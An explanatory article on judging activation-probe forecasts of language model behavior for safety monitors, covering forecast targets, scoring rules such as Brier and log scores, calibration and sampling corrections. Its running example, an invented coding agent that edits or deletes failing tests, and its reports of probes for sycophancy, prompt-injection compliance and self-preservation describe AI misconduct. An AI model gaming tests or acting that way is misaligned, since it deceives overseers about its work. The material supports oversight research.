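# How to verify probe forecasts of a language model's behavior

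## What a probe forecasts and what the forecast is checked against

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. To compute them, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the text. An activation probe is a much smaller model that takes an activation as input and estimates something else, such as the chance that the language model is about to refuse a request.

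Most probes are linear. For an activation h, a typical probe computes a forecast probability f as

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where w holds one learned weight for each number in h, and b is a learned constant. Training adjusts w and b on examples with known answers and leaves the language model itself alone.

A language model computes activations for the prompt before it writes the first word of its answer, so a probe on those activations can warn a safety monitor while there is still time to stop the run. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the activation of the last prompt token, at layer 18 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes forecast whether the model would refuse or comply, and whether it would break a required output format. Forecasts whose confidence fell below a threshold were discarded. On a mix of malicious and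 harmless requests, forecasts for 83% of the prompts met the threshold, and more than 90% of those matched what the model then did. On one set of questions, some of them unanswerable, only a little over 15% of forecasts met it.

A run is one sampled completion, or one complete attempt by an agent. Because sampling is random, two runs from the same prompt with the same settings can end in different behavior. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, drew ten responses to each prompt in several behavioral test sets. Depending on the model and the test set, between 23% and 88% of the prompts produced both outcomes. Small differences in wording can greatly change how likely each outcome is. One response to a harmful request opened with "Okay, so I need to" and another with "Alright, so I need to". The model complied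 in 70% of the completions resampled after the first opening and 40% of those resampled after the second. A forecast made before the opening could be reliably right only if it gave a probability instead of a yes or no.

### Detecting behavior and forecasting it

A coding agent with a failing test can repair the code or edit the test so that it passes. A probe detects the edit if it fires once the edited test is in the transcript, and forecasts the edit if it gives it a high probability while the agent is still reading the bug report. Both kinds of probe are linear models on activations, and a developer could easily use one in place of the other.

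Kortukov and colleagues tested whether that substitution works for six behaviors. They used multiple-choice questions, with one option matching the behavior, to test for preferring a small immediate reward, seeking wealth, and preferring self-preservation. They used free-form answers to test for refusing harmful requests, obeying instructions inserted into the data (prompt injection), and siding with a user who is in the wrong (sycophancy). The four models they studied, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B, all write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

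To label the data, the researchers sampled ten base responses to each prompt at temperature 1.0 and split them into sentences. They cut each response off after every sentence, had the model complete the rest ten times, and recorded the share of completions that showed the behavior. (The appendix lists 30 completions for the DeepSeek model.) With ten completions, this share is a noisy estimate of how likely the behavior is from that point. They then trained a logistic regression probe to predict these shares from middle-layer activations at the end of each sentence. For each behavior, they used 100 items for training and a separate 100 for evaluation.

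The probes' forecasts were scored on two measures. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the forecast and the observed frequency. Binarized accuracy is the share of cases in which the two fall on the same side of 0.5. In all 24 combinations of model and behavior, the probes beat both random forecasts and a constant forecast of the data set's mean. Mean absolute error was around 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice behaviors and typically 0.1 to 0.2 for the free-form ones. Binarized accuracy ranged from 64% to 91% and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations.

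These forecasts are useful, though the accuracy figures make some of them look better than they are. Without steering, gpt-oss-20b gave the wealth-seeking answer in only 7.7% of runs. With an average that low, fewer than one prompt in six can have a frequency above 0.5, so a constant forecast of "unlikely" would be correct for the rest.

To compare forecasting with detection, Kortukov and colleagues trained the same kind of probe only on activations from the final answers, where the behavior is already in the text. They then used this detector to forecast the behavior from earlier points in the reasoning. It did much worse than the forecasting probe on every behavior. The gap narrowed towards the last third of the reasoning and was close to zero on the final answers.

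They conclude that models represent future behavior and past behavior through different features. That may well be right, but a probe trained only on finished answers had no training on activations from the middle of a chain of reasoning, and that alone could cause some of its errors. Under either explanation, a good record at recognizing behavior in finished text is no evidence that a probe can forecast it.

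### Three different targets

"The probe predicts test editing" can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different comparison.

The narrowest target a probe can forecast is the outcome of one run, such as whether the agent edits the test (coded 1) or does not (coded 0). A probe can also forecast the behavior probability p, the chance that a new run from the given prompt, under fixed sampling settings, shows the behavior. An evaluator can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by running the prompt K times and calculating the fraction of runs that show the behavior.

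A perfect forecast of p can still look poor when checked against single outcomes. If p is 0.6, an evaluator who turns the forecast into "the agent will edit the test" will be wrong in 40% of runs, even though no better forecast was available before the run began. The probability given the first twenty steps of a run can be far from the probability given the prompt alone, because some of the random draws have already happened.

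Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) treat the two targets separately in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained probes on a model's activations before it generated an answer, to forecast success on mathematics and coding problems. One target was the expected success rate, estimated from 50 runs per prompt for smaller models and 5 for the larger gpt-oss-20b. The other was a single yes-or-no result under a stated rule, which counted a success if one deterministic answer was correct, if the most frequent of several sampled answers was correct, or if at least one of several answers was correct.

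The choice of rule can greatly change the target. If a prompt has a success rate of 0.4, the probability of at least one success in five independent runs is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92. A forecast of 0.4 equals the success rate but is far too low as a forecast of at least one success in five runs.

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the yes-or-no results were easier to predict than the success rates. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they measured the success-rate probes by rank correlation on one set of problems and the yes-or-no probes by a different statistic on other sets.

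A behavior probability can also be defined in terms of a run that has already finished. In Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, one target is the chance that a new run on the same prompt will repeat the answer the model just gave. The forecaster in that paper is a fine-tuned copy of the whole language model rather than a small probe, but the definition applies equally well to probes.

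The third target is the distribution of a quantity, such as the number of files an agent will change. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the length of an answer, which varies between runs of the same prompt. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) forecasts how the average activation of an answer will vary across runs. A single number can summarize such a distribution fairly without showing how wide it is.

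### What to fix before scoring

A probe's score means little unless the evaluator has written down the behavior, the judge, the moment of the forecast, the sampling settings, the population of prompts, and what counts as one case.

The definition of the behavior needs to state which outcome is coded 1 and which is coded 0. In the data of Kortukov and colleagues, "Refusal" is coded 1 when the model complies and 0 when it refuses, so a reader who assumes the reverse would misread every forecast as its opposite. The judge is the rule, person or model that decides whether a run showed the behavior. Kortukov and colleagues used text matching for five behaviors and a judge model for refusal. Their sycophancy rule assigns 1 to a response that clears a user who was in the wrong, but the worked example in their appendix assigns 1 to a response that blames the user. Anyone reusing those labels has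 to find out which coding the data follow. The evaluator also needs a policy for runs that the judge cannot classify. Levy and colleagues kept a prompt only if their software could extract an answer from at least five of its ten runs.

Forecasting gets much harder as the event gets further away, so a probe's performance figure is misleading without that distance. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded coding agents at work and trained probes to forecast whether the code would pass its tests some number of steps later. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. On their two benchmarks, the best probes reached about 0.77 and 0.82 for the code as it stood, but only about 0.55 and 0.65 for the code 25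 steps later.

A live monitor must also be able to identify the moment. It can't identify the halfway point of a run, because nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) therefore places its checkpoints after a fixed number of turns.

Sampling settings belong in the definition because p depends on them. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw, so the same prompt can have a different behavior probability at 1.0, which Kortukov and colleagues used, than at 0.6, which Levy and colleagues used. Length limits matter too, since a run that hits the limit may stop before the behavior appears. He and Jiralerspong tie their learned distributions to the decoding rule, the chat template and the cap on answer length, among other choices.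 Reasoning effort is another setting to include. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised it from low to high for gpt-oss-20b, the model's success rate on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUC of their linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

The population of prompts determines the base rate, which is the overall frequency of the behavior, and can also affect the probe's score. Silva and colleagues used a probe to forecast whether code would parse. Its AUC stayed below 0.60 on a benchmark of Python tasks, where more than 92% of the code versions parsed, but reached 0.78 on a benchmark with several programming languages, where just over half parsed. Exclusions also change the population. Merzouk and colleagues dropped every answer that reached the length limit, so their results apply only to answers that finish within it.

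The last item, the unit, causes the most trouble. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two programming tasks from the Django project that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of a task the same score, the task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for one task and 0.9 for the other. Its AUC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within either task, because all ten attempts receive the same score. The predictor is good for deciding which tasks should get more computing power, but worthless for deciding whether to halt a run in progress.

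Large benchmarks make the problem worse. In two of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the AUC consisted of runs of different tasks.

The unit also affects how much evidence there is. Cutting ten responses to each of a hundred prompts after every sentence yields thousands of labeled points, but neighboring points share nearly all of their text, and there are still only a hundred prompts. The same reasoning applies to splitting data into training and test sets. Silva and colleagues collected up to ten runs per task and kept all runs of a task in the same set, so that a probe could not score well by recognizing a task from its training data.

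### Weather forecasts and the advantage of a rerun

Meteorologists have long checked probabilities against events, a practice they call forecast verification. A World Meteorological Organization working group describes it in an online guide, *Forecast verification*, as comparing a forecast with what occurred, or with a good estimate of it. The aims are to monitor forecast quality, find out what the forecaster is getting wrong, and compare forecasting systems.

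A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was good. If the forecast was a 30% chance of rain and it rained, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. *Radar Maxima* (2025), which describes a system for forecasting heavy rain, notes that when an event with a low forecast probability occurs, it counts somewhat against the system, but only many cases can show whether the system forecasts well. Verification therefore compares many forecasts with their outcomes, and the same basic procedure applies to probes.

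Probe forecasts have an advantage over weather forecasts in the observations available to check them. *EnScale* (2025) notes that each moment in the weather has "only a single ground truth from observations". To check whether a 30% chance of rain was the right forecast for Tuesday, a meteorologist has to pool Tuesday with other days that received the same forecast, and those days may have differed in their true chances of rain.

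An evaluator can run a language model on the same prompt many times. Suppose a probe forecasts a 0.5 probability of a behavior for each of a hundred prompts, and the behavior appears in half of the runs. Every prompt might have a behavior probability of 0.5, or fifty prompts might always lead to the behavior and fifty never, in which case the probe has missed the differences between them. The evaluator cannot tell which is true from one run per prompt, but can find out by running each prompt several times.

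Kortukov and colleagues needed between 4 and 40 hours on one to four data-center GPUs to resample a single model for a single behavior. With an agent, the evaluator must also restore the files, tools and accounts to their starting state before each rerun, or the runs will start from different conditions. Even then, the frequency from a finite number of runs is only an estimate of p.

### An invented data set: the agent that edits tests

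A small invented data set lets us compute scores exactly. The behavior is again a coding agent editing a failing test instead of fixing the code. The judge is a rule that inspects the agent's changes, and we assume for now that it makes no mistakes. The probe makes its forecast after the agent has read the task and before the agent's first action. Sampling settings stay fixed. A case is one prompt when the target is the behavior probability, and one run when the target is an outcome.

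The population consists of four equally common groups of prompts, and every prompt in a group has the same probability of eliciting the behavior. Two groups form family A, which contains routine tasks, and the other two form family B, which contains very hard tasks. We compare two probes on this population.

| Prompt group | Family | Behavior probability p | Forecast of Probe S | Forecast of Probe F |
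|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A (routine) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A2 | A (routine) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B1 | B (very hard) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B2 | B (very hard) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The base rate is (0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.45. Probe S ranks all four groups correctly, but its forecasts are 0.1 too low for A2 and 0.2 too high for B1. Probe F distinguishes only between the two families. Its forecasts are the families' average behavior probabilities, 0.1 and 0.8, so an evaluator who checks it family by family will find no error. It resembles the predictor in the Django example, which responded to the task but not to differences within it.

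Kortukov and colleagues used two measures, mean absolute error and binarized accuracy. When we compute them with the true probabilities instead of observed frequencies, Probe S has a mean absolute error of 0.075 and Probe F has one of 0.15. Both probes have a binarized accuracy of 100%, because every forecast in the table is on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability.

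## Choosing a scoring rule for probability forecasts

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast based on the outcome that followed. The choice of rule matters because people adapt to it. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) warned of weather forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will do. Brier proposed a score for probabilities that would give forecasters nothing to gain by doing this.

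Developers choose layers, training settings and probes by comparing scores. If a distorted probability scores better than the true one, they will end up choosing distorted probes, even though a probe can't deliberately game its score.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery give the standard account in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007). They trace the term to Winkler and Murphy (1968) and the idea to Good (1952). They treat scores as rewards, but the Brier and log scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

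### The Brier score

Let f be the forecast and let y be the outcome of one run, coded 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score for that run is (f − y)², and an evaluator averages it over many runs. If the behavior probability is p, the score is (1 − f)² with probability p and f² with probability 1 − p. Its expected value is therefore

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

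The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible uncertainty, which comes from the model's random sampling and doesn't depend on the forecast. The term (f − p)² is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Nothing in the proof is specific to weather, so the Brier score applies to probes unchanged, as long as the judge labels the runs correctly.

In the test-editing example, the irreducible uncertainty is 0 for A1, 0.16 for A2, 0.24 for B1 and 0 for B2. The average, 0.10, is the expected score of a perfect forecast. Probe S is off by 0.1 on A2 and 0.2 on B1, so its expected score is 0.10 + (0.01 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.1125. Probe F is off by 0.1 on both A groups and 0.2 on both B groups, so its expected score is 0.125. A constant forecast of the base rate, 0.45, has an expected score of 0.2475.

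The two probes' scores look close only because both include the same 0.10 of sampling noise. Without that noise, Probe F's error is twice Probe S's. Probe F's forecasts are the best available to a probe that can tell the families apart but not the groups within them, because a family's average behavior probability minimizes the expected Brier score for that family. Probe S gets two groups wrong but still scores better, because separating the groups reduces its error more than those two mistakes increase it.

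Published Brier scores use one of two scales. Brier's 1950 paper added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", which gives a range of 0 to 2. The other scale counts only the error for "rain", so its scores are half as large. On the 0 to 2 scale, ten real forecasts in the paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42, and always forecasting no rain would have scored 0.60. A forecaster with no skill therefore does better by giving the base rate than by predicting the more likely outcome with certainty.

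### The log score

The log score is −ln f if the behavior occurs and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. Its expected value is

−p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

When f equals p, this is the entropy of the outcome, which plays the part that p(1 − p) plays in the Brier score. Subtracting the entropy leaves the excess caused by a wrong forecast:

D = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

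This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = f/p shows that the first term of D is at least p − f, and the same step shows that the second term is at least f − p. These bounds sum to zero, so D is at least zero, and it equals zero only when f = p. The log score is therefore strictly proper as well.

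### What other common measures miss

Researchers who forecast model behavior often report metrics other than proper scores. Kortukov and colleagues used mean absolute error and accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5, and Levy and colleagues used rank correlation. He and Jiralerspong used a proper score for their forecasts of activations, but for behavior they reported AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern more broadly in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, where they had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of the papers at two of the conferences used accuracy, while neither the Brier score nor the log score reached 15%.

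The table gives expected values for the test-editing example over a very large number of single runs. Higher is better for accuracy and AUROC, and lower is better for the rest.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error | Accuracy at 0.5 | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.100 | 0.293 | 0.200 | 85% | 0.929 | 0 |
| Probe S | 0.1125 | 0.331 | 0.175 | 85% | 0.929 | 0.075 |
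| Probe F | 0.125 | 0.413 | 0.250 | 85% | 0.854 | 0 |
| Constant 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.688 | 0.495 | 55% | 0.500 | 0 |

Absolute error, |f − y|, isn't a proper score. For group B1, where p is 0.6, the honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected absolute error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of only 0.40. The expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40, which correctly favor the honest forecast. In general, the expected absolute error is p + f(1 − 2p), which is linear in f, so the best forecast is 0 or 1 unless p is exactly 0.5. This is why Probe S scores better than the true probabilities in the table: both of its errors exaggerate the probability of the more likely outcome. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same fault in the "linear score", which rewards a forecaster with the probability assigned to whatever happened. For a yes-or-no outcome, that reward is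 one minus the absolute error.

Kortukov and colleagues compared forecasts with the observed frequency in ten runs instead of with single outcomes, which makes the problem with absolute error milder but doesn't remove it. If the true probability is 0.05, ten runs show no instance of the behavior about 60% of the time. A forecast of 0 has an expected absolute error of 0.050, and a forecast of 0.05 has an expected absolute error of about 0.060, so the wrong forecast scores better on average. With squared error, forecasting the true probability gives the lowest expected error for any number of runs.

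Accuracy at 0.5 depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, classify it as proper but not strictly proper, because the true probability gets the best expected accuracy but so does any other forecast on the same side of 0.5. Forecasting 0.49 for every routine task and 0.51 for every very hard one would match the 85% accuracy in the table, but the expected Brier score would be 0.243, barely better than always forecasting the base rate.

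AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the AUC from the previous section, with ties counting as half. It compares pairs of forecasts, so it depends only on their order. Dividing all of Probe S's forecasts by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.929, even though the forecast for prompts that always lead to test editing falls to 0.10. The expected Brier score rises to 0.379, far worse than the constant forecast's score.

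Rank correlation has the same gap. It compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the observed frequencies, so, as Levy and colleagues point out, shifting, compressing or otherwise rescaling the forecasts doesn't change it if their order stays the same. Forecasts of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 for the four groups have a perfect rank correlation with the true probabilities but an expected Brier score of 0.455. Levy and colleagues also report Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It wouldn't reveal the error in these forecasts either, because the points lie close to a straight line, though not the one on which forecasts equal the true probabilities.

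Expected calibration error (ECE) has nearly the opposite fault. To compute it, an evaluator sorts forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a forecaster can bring ECE close to zero by always predicting the overall average. In the table, the constant forecast and Probe F both have a perfect ECE, while Probe S has the worst of the four. Someone who selected by ECE would reject Probe S, the better probe, and could end up with a monitor that gives every prompt the same forecast.

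In a finite sample, ECE can even be lower for a constant forecast than for the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If a forecaster reports them exactly, no two forecasts are equal, so ECE without bins compares each forecast with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and every gap is at least 1/3. If the forecaster always reports 0.5, ECE compares 0.5 with the average outcome over all the cases, and the gap shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

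Binning helps, but *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias towards coarse forecasts remains. In its comparison of image classifiers, the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality reversed when the number of bins rose from 5 to 2,000. Both papers offer a repaired measure based on the squared sum of the errors in each bin. This measure no longer penalizes forecasts of the true probabilities, but in a large sample a constant base-rate forecast scores almost as well, so the measure can't replace the Brier score.

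These disagreements occur in real monitors. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares ways of predicting a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. A monitor that combined hidden states with other features had the highest AUROC but also the highest ECE, 0.171, while a monitor that used hidden states alone had the best Brier score. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studies language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One method of extracting their confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.666 on an oracle built on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-3-27B, the same method had an ECE of 0.151 and an AUROC of 0.905. An evaluator who saw only the ECEs would therefore choose differently from one who saw only the AUROCs.

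### Several outcomes and levels of severity

An agent faced with a failing test might repair the code, edit the test or give up, and these outcomes have no natural order. For a forecast f₁, f₂, f₃ that sums to 1, the multi-category Brier score is the sum of (f_j − y_j)² over the categories, where y_j is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. If the forecast is 0.5 for repairing, 0.3 for editing and 0.2 for giving up, and the agent edits the test, the score is 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78. The score is strictly proper because the earlier proof applies to each category. With two categories, it is Brier's original score, which is twice the modern one.

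When there are several categories, the log score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the category that occurred. It does not depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other categories.

Severity levels have an order, which the multi-category Brier score and the log score both ignore. Suppose level 0 means the agent leaves the test alone, level 1 means it loosens the test, and level 2 means it deletes the test. Two probes each assign level 2 a probability of 0.2. Probe X assigns 0.7 to level 1 and 0.1 to level 0, while Probe Y assigns 0.1 to level 1 and 0.7 to level 0. If the agent deletes the test, both probes get a Brier score of 1.14 and a log score of 1.61, even though Probe X assigned a probability of 0.9 to the agent loosening or deleting the test and Probe Y assigned only 0.3.

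The ranked probability score, which goes back to a 1969 paper by the meteorologist Epstein, gives credit for that. It uses cumulative probabilities:

RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)²

F_k is the forecast probability that the severity is at most k, and O_k is 1 if the observed severity is at most k and 0 if it isn't. The sum runs over every level except the highest, where F_k and O_k are always 1. For Probe X, the cumulative probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8 and both values of O_k are 0, so the score is 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.65. Probe Y's score is 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. Each term is an ordinary Brier score for the event "severity at most k", so the total is strictly proper too.

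Not everyone agrees that near misses deserve credit. Gneiting and Raftery cite the statistician Bernardo, who argued that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability given to the true value or values close to it. I expect few operators of a safety monitor would agree, since a near miss such as "loosens the test" would at least have led someone to investigate.

The ranked probability score, which is used in weather forecasting, also works for forecasts of a model's behavior, with one correction. It counts each step between levels equally, but deleting a test may be much worse than loosening one. An evaluator can multiply each step's term by a positive weight, and the score stays strictly proper if the evaluator fixes the weights before anyone sees the results. For quantities with no fixed levels, such as the length of an answer, forecasters use a continuous version of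 the score.

### Brier score or log score

Both scores are strictly proper, so the choice between them depends on how heavily to penalize a confident mistake. The table shows each score's penalty when the behavior occurs after a low-probability forecast.

| Forecast before the behavior occurred | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
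| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens, lowering its forecast probability from 0.01 to 0.001 hardly changes the Brier penalty but adds 2.3 to the log penalty. A single forecast of exactly 0 for an event that happens makes the average log score of the whole data set infinite. In an example from Dimitriadis and colleagues, the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 to 0.193), but their log score was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587.

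The same thing could happen to Probe S, which gives group B2 a probability of 1. If one B2 run in a thousand left the test alone, the probe's expected Brier score would rise from 0.1125 to 0.11275, and its expected log score would become infinite. The formula for a linear probe never produces exactly 0 or 1, but a computer may round its output to either. An evaluator can avoid infinite scores by limiting forecasts to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, and has to report that range along with the score. The score remains proper, but it can't distinguish between forecasts beyond the same limit.

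In a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, the economist Reinhard Selten objects that the log score treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". His objection seems fair when the forecast has little effect on anyone's precautions, but it is weaker when an operator might drop a safeguard because a probe gave sabotage zero probability.

Suppose an operator halts a run whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold c. If missing the behavior is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.01. Flores and colleagues show that the Brier and log scores are both averages, over all thresholds, of the loss from acting on the forecast. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights them by 1 / (c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. The log score therefore suits monitors that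 must act on small probabilities, although scoring forecasts of rare behavior has other difficulties.

The choice between proper scoring rules doesn't matter when one probe is never worse than the other at any threshold, as with Probe S here. Below a threshold of 0.1, Probe F would halt A1 runs for no reason. Above 0.8, it would miss B2 runs that always lead to the behavior. Between those values, both probes halt the same groups. No proper scoring rule can therefore rank Probe F above Probe S. When each probe does better at some thresholds, the evaluator has to decide which thresholds are realistic, and Flores and colleagues provide versions of both scores restricted to a chosen range. Unless there is a reason to emphasize small probabilities, the Brier score is the safer default because a single forecast can't dominate it.

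### When a ranking is enough

Many monitors use their scores to rank runs, not as probabilities, and send the most suspicious runs to a reviewer or a more expensive model. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) argues that for a fixed review budget, only the order of the scores matters. If reviewers can check 5% of the answers, any rescaling that keeps the order selects the same 5%, so the scores don't need to be calibrated.

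They are right about that case. If reviewers can check a quarter of the runs in the test-editing example and use Probe S to choose them, they check all of group B2 and catch 56% of the test edits, the same share as with the true probabilities. Probe S's errors on A2 and B1 don't change this result. Probe F can't separate B1 from B2, so reviewers using it catch 44%.

Operators who know their budget, meaning the share of answers they can check, should measure performance at that budget rather than rely on AUROC. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given share of errors in the data, AUROC depends only on the fraction of errors caught, averaged over every possible budget. A budget of 80% therefore counts as much as one of 5%. They compared two ways of finding a model's wrong answers to math problems, using either the model's own yes-or-no judgment of its answer or a probe on its activations while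 it made that judgment. For Qwen2.5 on a set of school math problems, they could not establish a difference in AUROC, but at a 5% budget the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also found that monitors with AUROCs above 0.93 did not necessarily make useful alarms.

A ranking is not enough when the number of interventions isn't fixed. An operator who halts a run only when its risk justifies the interruption needs to know that risk. With a threshold of 0.7, Probe S would wrongly halt B1 runs, whose true probability is 0.6. Flores and colleagues likewise recommend ranking measures when cases compete for a limited number of places, and the Brier score when each decision is separate and the exact threshold is uncertain.

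A reviewer who triages runs across different behaviors also needs probabilities, even with a fixed budget. Suppose one run has a 2% chance of deleting a production database, which would do 100 units of damage, and another has a 50% chance of editing a test, which would do 1 unit. The expected damage is 2 units for the first run and 0.5 for the second, so the reviewer should look at the database run first. If the database probe's forecasts were all ten times too low, its AUROC would be unchanged, but the database run's expected damage would be calculated as 0.2 units and the reviewer would look at the test run first.

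When the intervention is a second attempt with more computing power, routing should depend on how likely that attempt is to change the result. Even a perfect ranking of risk can be wrong for this purpose, because a model may fail a hopeless problem on every attempt. Gulati and Wunder tested this kind of routing by sending 10% of the problems for several new attempts and taking the most common answer. Choosing the problems with the probe gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random in both experiments, but it beat the model's own judgment only where that judgment was weaker.

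## Correcting for few runs and for wrong labels

The scores in the test-editing example so far are expected values, calculated from the true behavior probabilities. In practice, an evaluator has a limited number of runs from each prompt and a judge that sometimes labels them wrongly. More runs per prompt reduce the sampling noise but don't remove the judge's consistent errors, so the two problems need separate corrections.

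### The excess in squared error

Suppose an evaluator runs a prompt K times and sees the behavior in a share q of the runs. On average q equals p, but it varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/K. The expected squared error against q is therefore

E[(f − q)²] = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)/K

The second term is the irreducible uncertainty divided by K. It would be there even if the forecast were perfect.

The evaluator doesn't know p but can estimate this excess from q. The expected value of q(1 − q) is p(1 − p)(K − 1)/K, which is a little less than p(1 − p) because the runs lie closer to their own average than to p. Dividing q(1 − q) by K − 1 therefore gives p(1 − p)/K on average, and the corrected squared error

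(f − q)² − q(1 − q)/(K − 1)

has an expected value of exactly (f − p)². With two runs it simplifies to (f − y₁)(f − y₂), the product of the two separate errors.

In the test-editing example, the irreducible uncertainty averages 0.10, so using ten runs per prompt adds 0.01 to every probe's squared error. The correction lowers probe S's error from 0.0225 to 0.0125, probe F's from 0.035 to 0.025, and a perfect forecast's from 0.01 to 0. The corrected value for a single prompt can be negative. For example, it is −0.018 when the forecast is 0.2 and the behavior appears in two of ten runs. The evaluator should keep negative values, because replacing them with zero would raise the average again.

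Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives a correction of the same form for weather forecasts. Weather centers run a forecasting model several times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs that predict rain can serve as the forecast. This forecast is a noisy frequency, and it is compared with a single observed outcome. For a probe, the noisy frequency is the observation instead, so the correction applies with forecast and observation exchanged.

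The problem is also milder for probes. In the weather case the noise depends on the forecast, so an uncorrected score can rank the worse forecaster higher. If the true chance of rain is 0.25, Ferro shows that a forecaster with two model runs gets the best expected Brier score when neither run ever predicts rain. For a probe, the excess p(1 − p)/K doesn't depend on f, so it adds the same amount to the error of every probe tested on the same prompts, and the better probe still has the lower squared error on average. The correction matters for measuring how large an error is, or for comparing results from different prompts or different numbers of runs. For example, Probe F's error is 1.6 times as large as Probe S's before the correction and twice as large after it.

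A probe's error can also be expressed as a number of reruns. Running each prompt n times and using the observed frequency as the forecast would give an expected squared error of 0.10/n in this example. Probe S, with an error of 0.0125, is therefore as accurate as eight reruns per prompt, and Probe F is as accurate as four.

### The floor under absolute error

Absolute error has no such simple correction. The table shows the expected absolute error of a perfect forecast when the evaluator checks it against an observed frequency.

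| Behavior probability | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.056 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.131 | 0.097 | 0.057 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.012 |

Subtracting this floor from a reported error understates the true error. With ten runs per prompt in the test-editing example, the mean absolute error is 0.054 for a perfect forecast and 0.083 for Probe S. The difference is 0.029, but Probe S's true mean absolute error is 0.075. Noise in the frequencies sometimes moves them towards a wrong forecast, so it adds much less to a bad forecast's error than to a perfect one's.

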